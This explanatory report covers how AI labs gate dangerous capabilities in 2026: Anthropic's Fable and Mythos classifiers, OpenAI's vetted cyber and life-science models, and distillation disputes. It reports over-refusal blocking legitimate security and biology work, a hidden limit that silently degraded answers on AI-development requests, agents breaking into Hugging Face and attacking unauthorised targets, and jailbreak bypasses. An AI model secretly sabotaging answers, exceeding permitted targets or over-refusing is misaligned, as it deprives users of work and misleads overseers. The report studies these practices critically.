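Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable performs like Mythos in the rest. The rate may vary widely between customers, from someone who uses Fable to write reports and never triggers a classifier to a security researcher or virologist who triggers one constantly.

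The biology classifier was much broader than the ones on earlier models, which had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic said it made the change because it worried about well-funded groups using the model for dangerous research, and because the model had become good at real laboratory problems. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's outer shell, which matters for gene therapy. Mythos-class models beat software built specifically for proteins, though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The company feared that somebody could use the same ability to design a dangerous virus.

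Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. It needs the records to catch attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless alone. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Businesses that had chosen Anthropic because it would not store their data still lost that benefit when using these models.

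### Why the classifiers block so much harmless work

Anthropic sets the classifiers to trigger on many requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a *safety margin*, and it gave Fable 5 a much wider one than any earlier model.

Harmful requests are so rare that a classifier set strictly, with a margin for safety, blocks mostly harmless ones. To use made-up numbers, suppose customers send 10 million requests and 1,000 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest misses 100 harmful requests and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. If the company lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 99%, it might wrongly flag 2%. It would then miss only 10 harmful requests but block about 200,000 harmless ones.

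The margin also protects against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the classifier's boundary, and with a wide margin, the work they reach there is probably harmless. Anthropic is most concerned about a *universal* jailbreak, one prompt that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Before launch, outside testers in a programme that paid for discoveries spent over 1,000 hours looking for one and found none, but AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic says it probably cannot prevent such jailbreaks completely and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

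### The hidden limits on AI development

Unlike the other safeguards at launch, one let Fable keep answering but made its answers worse without telling the user. It applied to requests for help with building a frontier language model, such as work on a pretraining pipeline or a new AI chip. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which lists three possible methods. Anthropic could alter the prompt, use "steering vectors" (numbers added to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction), or attach a small trained add-on of the same kind as LoRA. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

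Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker protections. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but the terms would not stop companies that were willing to break them.

Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that conflicts with Anthropic's goals. Many other researchers also protested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted that Anthropic may refuse to help rivals build frontier models, whether for safety or commercial advantage, but considered the original approach a serious mistake. Within two days, Anthropic had replaced the hidden limits with a classifier that visibly redirects flagged requests to an Opus model.

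Even people who accept the aim of these limits have strong reason to object to keeping them secret. A researcher who sees a refusal can use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a worsened answer may waste weeks on a bad design or publish a wrong conclusion about what Fable can do. Hidden limits also make Anthropic's other figures harder to trust. A count of fallbacks would have missed these limits because they never triggered one. A customer whose requests passed through a trained add-on would also not have been using quite the same model as a Mythos partner.

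The visible version can still block legitimate work. A researcher who trains models to study their safety needs some of the same tools as a competitor, and a classifier that has only the request as input may not distinguish between them. Anthropic replies that the classifier is narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

### The export control directive

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government order, issued under export control powers, to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both in the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

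The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to identify software flaws.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this justified a recall. It argues that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so requiring withdrawal over a single narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts, but said the order did not meet that standard.

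Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. This is good evidence that the reported bypass gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the safeguards themselves. Anthropic had told the public that Fable was safe to release because its safeguards were strong, and an outside team had found a gap in them within days. A government could reasonably want to know how serious the gap was before it stopped worrying. But the order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users didn't need a bypass because they already had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

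On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

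The company also made four commitments:

- It will give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release.
- It will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic presented these as an extension of existing cooperation and did not say whether the government had required any of them.

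Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on added ability. A common scale would have given the company and the government specific criteria to argue about in June, though they could still have disagreed about the scores.

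The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, treats the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. At the start of June, the Mythos programme was expanding into more than 15 countries, but when Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about partners abroad.

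### Complaints, and what changed by version 5.2

Security workers had reason to complain from the start. At the launch, Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable would turn away some legitimate security work. The classifier added after the directive made the problem worse. In Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

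Biologists fared worse, because Anthropic had launched Fable with almost every biology question blocked. Mowshowitz called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company expected the frustration. The company chose a crude classifier because building a precise one first would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months.

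The company also argues that beneficial and dangerous work in biology are hard to separate. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on a toxic part of snake venom. A person with bad intentions can describe dangerous work as this kind of research.

In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules about what is harmless, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now explain a blood test or help a doctor with a clinical question. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic admitted that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The change therefore mainly helped patients, students and doctors, while the researchers who stood to gain most from a stronger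 model still had to wait for vetted access.

Later that month Anthropic let more defenders benefit from Mythos 5 without giving them direct access, by putting it inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because a user can steer the model towards an attack. A customer who receives only suggested repairs has no prompt in which to ask for an exploit. This works well for routine repairs, but it does not help a researcher with a question that the product's designers did not foresee.

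Version 5.1, on 1 September, loosened the cybersecurity rules. Fable users could now search source code for flaws, as Opus 5 users already could. Writing exploits, simulating attacks on a network and searching compiled programs for flaws still triggered a fallback. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Some of that drop came from allowing previously forbidden work, so the full 60% cannot be attributed to a more accurate classifier.

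Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule at the same time. Under a new system, business customers will store the records on cloud servers they control, and by default their own staff will do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention. This addresses the privacy complaint, but in the meantime Anthropic gives up some of the records it had called necessary for catching complex attacks.

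In October Anthropic opened a formal route to Mythos for security professionals through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously offered vetted teams Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the program now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, and Glasswing members move into the tier called Specialized Access. Anthropic also says there that its public models still block most cybersecurity work. A second programme vets life scientists.

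Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. They are again one model, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos differs only in its more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The model is stronger and cheaper than the June version, and organisations can apply for Mythos.

| | Mythos Preview (April) | Version 5 (June) | Version 5.1 (September) | Version 5.2 (November) |
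|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | None | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
| Who could get Mythos | About 50 organisations, and about 200 after the June expansion | Glasswing partners, with some biology researchers to follow | Vetted US organisations in security and life sciences | Organisations that pass vetting for security or biomedical research |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $25 and $125 | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50, with cheaper re-reading of stored text | $8 and $40 |

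The biology safeguards still serve a purpose. In a test of Mythos 5.2, teams with access to the model worked on difficult scenarios, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that tests like this would give advance warning of a model that does.

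The head start in cybersecurity has so far achieved less than Anthropic hoped. Glasswing partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but somebody has to verify each one, tell the software's maintainers, and get a fix to users. In October Anthropic (2026) said it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The advantage is also temporary. In June the company expected other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and by autumn the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

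### Compared with making a new model

The clearest advantage of using the same weights is how much of the model's capability the public gets. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Because the underlying model is the same, the safeguards account for the gap of about five points, apart from chance. Fable 5 scored 42.0%, against 52.3% for Opus 5, even though Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are about equal in general ability. Fable 5's stricter classifiers probably explain part of that gap, so how much safeguards lower scores depends heavily on how Anthropic tunes them.

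Testing is also simpler than for a student model, which needs fresh tests for lost abilities and hidden traits. Fable should behave much like Mythos when the classifiers are not triggered, and Anthropic relied on this when it applied its tests of Mythos 5's behaviour to Fable 5. Anthropic can also correct mistakes quickly. In June it built and released a new cybersecurity classifier in under three weeks, whereas Moonshot cannot take back the weights of K3.1 Pro.

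Against this, every request gives an attacker another chance. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would pass one half at 69 attempts and reach 63% at 100. Real attempts are not independent. The chance may be lower because a classifier that stops one version of a request will often stop similar ones, or higher because attackers learn from failures. One success may not be enough, since a serious attack takes many steps and a classifier may catch a later one. Anthropic also monitors accounts over time and shuts down those that keep trying. This requires stored records, so a company that relies on safeguards has more reason to collect its customers' data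 than one that releases a weaker model.

The June shutdown showed another weakness of releasing one model under two names. Once the government doubted Fable's safeguards, it restricted Mythos as well, and defenders lost a tool they were already using. Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout. Anthropic would have avoided most of the dispute over safeguards if its public model had been less capable, because a jailbreak cannot unlock a skill the model doesn't have.

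Anthropic uses both approaches. It routes Fable's riskiest questions to a separate, weaker model, and Opus 5 has classifiers of its own. The routing limits what an attacker gets only when Fable's classifiers work, because a user who gets past them is talking to Mythos.

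## Specialist models for vetted users: OpenAI's cybersecurity and life-science models

OpenAI takes a general model that the public already uses, fine-tunes a copy for cybersecurity or biology, and offers the copy only to vetted users. Anthropic gives its vetted users the same weights as everyone else, but with looser classifiers. Meta and Google withheld a teacher model and released student models distilled from it, whereas OpenAI restricts the derived model because the extra training makes it refuse less, adds knowledge of a dangerous field, or both.

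### Four cybersecurity models

OpenAI made four of these models in 2026, all from general models that were publicly available.

| Specialist | Released | Public parent | Purpose of the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April | GPT-5.4 | Fewer refusals, and analysing compiled programs without their source code |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May, updated in June | GPT-5.5 | At first mainly fewer refusals, then more skill as well |
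| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Finding unknown flaws, chaining exploits, fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | GPT-6 Astra | Finding and exploiting flaws while staying on authorised targets |

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the first cybersecurity model as a version of GPT-5.4 with a lower "refusal boundary" for legitimate security work. GPT-5.5-Cyber is the clearest example of how a model can need tighter control than its parent without being more skilled. According to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test.

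OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. For vetted users, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but refused to attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the live attack and used it to break into a test service. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that the June update made the model "more permissive and more capable".

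OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version of the next model complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together.

| Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as the public gets it | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for vetted users with the outer filters off | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
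| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters barely changed the result, so nearly all these refusals came from the model's own training. OpenAI had to change the weights because loosening the classifiers would not have been enough.

The more requests a task involves, the more likely it is that the model will refuse at least one. If a security test takes five such requests and each succeeds or fails independently, GPT-5.6-Cyber would complete all five 77% of the time and GPT-5.5-Cyber 6% of the time. In practice, refusals probably cluster, which would narrow the gap, but an occasional refusal can still ruin a long task.

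These figures measure willingness, and the results for skill are more mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat its parent at turning known flaws into exploits and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse than its parent on a test that also graded the written report, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit writing, the parent did better within the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap was smaller at 600 turns.

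### GPT-6 Cyber and its parent

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical", the top level in its safety rules, for hacking. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that, with suitable tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI released Astra broadly with stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber has the same rating, but at first only a select group of approved customers could use it.

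*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many Linux flaws as were exploited in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Because GPT-5.6 Sol is an older general model, the comparison doesn't show how much the specialist training contributed.

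OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that an outside laboratory, Irregular, found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. Neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests. If Irregular is right, GPT-6 Cyber differs from its parent model more in which tasks it is willing to do than in its capabilities.

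The training also addressed a danger that vetting cannot prevent, because an honest customer's agent can still attack the wrong machine. In July, OpenAI agents in a test environment had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI built a test that gives the model a difficult assignment and surrounds it with easy targets it has no permission to attack. GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its permission in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With safety instructions added, GPT-6 Cyber did not do so in any observed run.

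### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI released its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, two days after GPT-5.4-Cyber. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind* describes it as the company's first model series for a particular field, fine-tuned for biochemistry, genomics and protein engineering. The first customers included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a later version that combined the life-science training with the coding and tool use of GPT-5.5, which was already public.

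OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind mainly because of what it can do. *Request access*, OpenAI's application page, calls it the company's most capable model for life-science research and gives that as the reason for vetting applicants. The model helps to analyse proteins, plan experiments and work out why laboratory procedures fail, all of which could also help someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen.

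Only organisations can apply for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, they need an Enterprise or Business agreement, and OpenAI limits access to approved users. One of its conditions is that the model be used for legitimate scientific research. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind* reported that at launch the model was available only to qualified companies in the United States. Everyone else could use a free add-on that connects OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. In September, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide.

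### How OpenAI vets cybersecurity users

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. There are two tiers. *Daybreak Blue* is for defensive work such as reviewing code, studying malware and investigating break-ins. *Daybreak Red* is for work that resembles an attack, such as testing a company's defences by trying to break in. The current rules, which OpenAI publishes on its help site, set different terms for each model:

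| Model | Public | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, except inside a Red-approved organisation | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
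| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

With a few exceptions, individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Persona, an identity-verification company, checks their identity. The check covers a government ID and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

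Organisations go through a longer process, set out in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*:

1. The organisation submits a form. OpenAI may ask about its security skills and the work it wants to do.
2. Persona checks that the business is what it claims to be.
3. OpenAI makes its own checks and decides whether the organisation qualifies for Blue, Red or both.
4. An administrator switches access on for approved staff or for a particular internal project. It is off by default.
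5. Staff turn Daybreak on for their requests.

Red customers must also use single sign-on, which lets an organisation control its employees' logins centrally. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI says it monitors use, and in April it warned that permissive models might not be available to customers whose data it does not retain. Some requests remain blocked even under Red.

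The work OpenAI allows vetted users to do can closely resemble the misuse it tries to block. When OpenAI described the earlier trusted-access version of GPT-5.5, it listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards would still block. Yet one of its August examples was a request for a tool that bypasses the Mac's password store and decrypts cookies saved by the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused. Either a security tester or a thief may need such a tool, so OpenAI relies on knowing who is asking.

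Individuals lose access if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying key. They must then fix the problem, repeat the identity check and apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also admits to a fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply.

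### Anthropic, Google and government customers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers a similar service with general models. Besides Mythos, Anthropic includes Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in every tier, so the tiers differ in what users may do with the models. At OpenAI, the tier also determines which models a customer can use. Google has followed Anthropic's approach more closely. Shao reports that Google gives vetted defenders its strongest Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the usual cybersecurity restrictions.

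Specialist models for government raise the same issue. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. The company said they refused less when handling classified material and better understood intelligence and defence documents. The public cannot use them, though a model's willingness to work with secret documents is weak evidence of its general ability. OpenAI has a separate application process for governments that want Daybreak.

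### Who gets left out

In April OpenAI argued that it should not decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It promised objective criteria for access and planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to checking who uses them.

The rules still favour established organisations, although OpenAI says a contract does not guarantee approval. A company with a security department can easily pass a business check and set up single sign-on, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program often cannot. The August announcement offered both tiers to approved individuals, but individuals now have no way to apply for Red, so independent researchers cannot use the models best suited to their work.

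O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that companies get protection while the open-source projects they depend on have no comparable budget. OpenAI has partly addressed this by giving more than 1,000 open-source projects free security scanning, but this does not give them more people to fix the problems it finds.

Access also depends on location. Daybreak is not available in every region, and SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI has tightened its restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to American companies for almost five months. Its April targets are not broken down by country or size of organisation, so they don't show how strongly the programme favours large American organisations.

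Safeguards slow defenders down. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them face high refusal rates across the leading models. Vetting did not always prevent refusals, since GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused more than four in ten of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. SpecterOps, a security company with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish that testimonial, so it is weak evidence of the usual benefit, but it suggests how much a few months' wait can hold defenders back.

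### Does vetting stop misuse?

The checks make some kinds of misuse harder. A criminal needs a convincing identity, and a stolen password is useless without the physical key. OpenAI can also trace activity to a real person or company, which should deter people who have something to lose. None of this stops an approved employee who misuses the model, or an attacker who takes over a computer where someone has already signed in.

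OpenAI's completion rates show how much more help vetted users get, but not how many attackers vetting turns away. A direct test would be to submit applications under false identities and count how many succeed. Regular figures on rejected applications and accounts closed for abuse would also help, although they could not show how much abuse went unnoticed.

The public parent model limits what vetting can achieve. If GPT-6 Cyber and Astra are about equally skilled, someone who gets past Astra's safeguards gains most of what OpenAI reserves for its Red customers. An attacker can also use an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs no approval. Vetting is therefore most useful for a short period after release, while the specialist model can still do things that public models cannot do or refuse to do. GPT-Rosalind may keep its advantage longer if its value lies in biological skills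 that general models lack.

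## Other companies that distil a lab's model, with and without permission

Anyone who can query a released model can save its answers and train another model on them. A company that releases a derived model therefore enables outsiders to make their own derivatives. Some do this with permission, but American AI companies spent much of 2026 trying to stop those who did it secretly.

### Distillation with permission

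In October 2024 OpenAI began offering distillation as a service. OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) describes how a customer writes a test for a task, saves a large model's answers to real requests, fine-tunes a smaller model on them, and runs the test again. The large models included GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the example smaller model was GPT-4o mini. Because the smaller model was an OpenAI model on OpenAI's platform, the customer got a cheaper model for one task but never held its weights.

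OpenAI's revised *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid customers to use its outputs to build a replacement for its models. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), the ban covers writing training data or tasks, grading answers and selecting data for such a model. It also applies to people who do this work for somebody else and don't train a model themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that services reselling direct access to OpenAI's models now need OpenAI's approval.

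Companies don't need such an arrangement to distil open-weight models released under a permissive licence. For example, NVIDIA trained one of the teacher models for Nemotron 3 Ultra on worked solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Apple and Gemini

The best-known private agreement is between Apple and Google, which announced a multi-year deal in January 2026 to base Apple's models on Gemini. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* notes that the companies disclosed no financial or technical details.

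In March, the news outlet The Information reported that Apple had complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and could produce smaller models from it. Gruber (2026) quotes the passage, which cites one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. MacTech's *Apple can now distill Gemini to customize it for Siri* (2026) attributes a further claim to The Information, that this access would let a smaller model imitate Gemini's internal computations, which can work better than imitating its answers.

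Apple confirmed part of this in June, when its head of AI, Amar Subramanya, said that four new models had been "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", as MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reported. Two of them, with 3 billion and 20 billion weights, run on Apple's devices. His remark did not cover a fifth, stronger model, which runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud. In its technical account, Apple writes that it built the family "in collaboration with Google", but mentions neither Gemini nor distillation.

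Apple has confirmed that it trained on Gemini's outputs. It has not confirmed whether it holds Gemini's weights, whether it used probabilities or only text, or which Gemini models were the teachers. If one of them was a model that Google does not sell to the public, Apple has been able to distil a model that ordinary customers cannot.

Apple's human graders preferred the new main server model to its predecessor on 64.7% of prompts and preferred the predecessor on 8.7%. Apple had also scaled up pretraining and changed the models' design, so these figures don't show how much Gemini contributed.

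### Accusations of copying

The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* says Apple is paying for what Chinese companies allegedly do in secret. The accusations began in early 2025, when OpenAI said that DeepSeek had built R1 by distilling OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

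| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, computer use, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Wright (2026) reports in *What Is AI Model Distillation?* that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of distilling its models without permission. In September, OpenAI said it had stopped another distillation campaign and linked the core of it to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Anthropic gave more detail about how it identified the companies it accused, such as account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders cannot easily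 check that either.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that a student model can acquire a skill such as coding from its teacher while learning little of the teacher's safety training. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says that this has already happened, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu distilled the hacking skills of leading American models.

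A copy isn't necessarily less safe than the original, because its developer can add safeguards. For example, Moonshot removed security data from part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. But the original model's developer can't control whether the copy has safeguards.

*The distillation panic*, published in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects AI, objects to the phrase "distillation attacks". It accepts that American companies should stop people from breaking into their APIs, but warns that the phrase could discredit a technique that researchers and businesses need.

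### Why companies hide the reasoning

Many current models write out their working before they answer. This *reasoning trace* often contains information that the answer leaves out, which makes it valuable training data. OpenAI shows users only a summary of the trace.

In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, OpenAI tested how much the full trace adds. An Astra-class teacher worked through coding tasks and defensive security tasks. Two students started from the same model. One trained on the summaries and the other on the full traces, and both then had a little reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 gives their scores, in per cent, on two tests of hacking skill:

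| Test and conditions | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, long reasoning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after it, long reasoning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench, after it, short reasoning | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before it, long reasoning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after it, long reasoning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on full traces was clearly better with a budget of about 520,000 tokens but worse with about 16,000, perhaps because it had learned to reason at greater length than the smaller budget allowed.

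The results support hiding the traces, but they also show that an outsider can do a lot without them. After reinforcement learning, the student that had seen only summaries scored about 73% as high as the other student on ExploitBench and 80% as high on SEC-bench Pro. A competitor would probably use far more reinforcement learning than OpenAI did. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that some defences that look effective straight after distillation stop working once the student trains further.

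### Defences and what they cost

OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, runs classifiers on requests and outputs, and looks for groups of accounts that act together. It closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. In its own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra's. Anthropic estimated in October that its new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

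Measures against unauthorised distillation also make the service somewhat worse for honest customers. With OpenAI's newer models, a developer whose software edits the earlier part of a conversation loses the reasoning that followed. The model must then redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can give a worse answer. Anthropic says it blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, though it charges for the requests it blocks. OpenAI gives no comparable figure in its statement.

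O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, makes the stronger objection that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning often shows the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. A summary may omit that sign. This leaves the customer less safe, and the companies' figures on blocked attacks don't include that loss.

### How much does copying help?

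People who want the US government to act say that copying helps Chinese developers a great deal. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents it as a way for them to make up for their shortage of computing power. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason" for their rapid progress. Anthropic says that progress depends on it "in significant part".

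Lambert thinks the effect is smaller and shrinking. A developer uses another company's outputs mainly at the start of post-training, to give its model some examples of good reasoning. That helps most in a field where the model is weak, such as advanced physics. The developer then spends a long time filtering data and doing reinforcement learning, which now account for much more of the final performance than they used to. Using a model like Fable to grade answers throughout that process would cost too much and yield little. Lambert also thinks the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so copying may not depend on access to the newest models.

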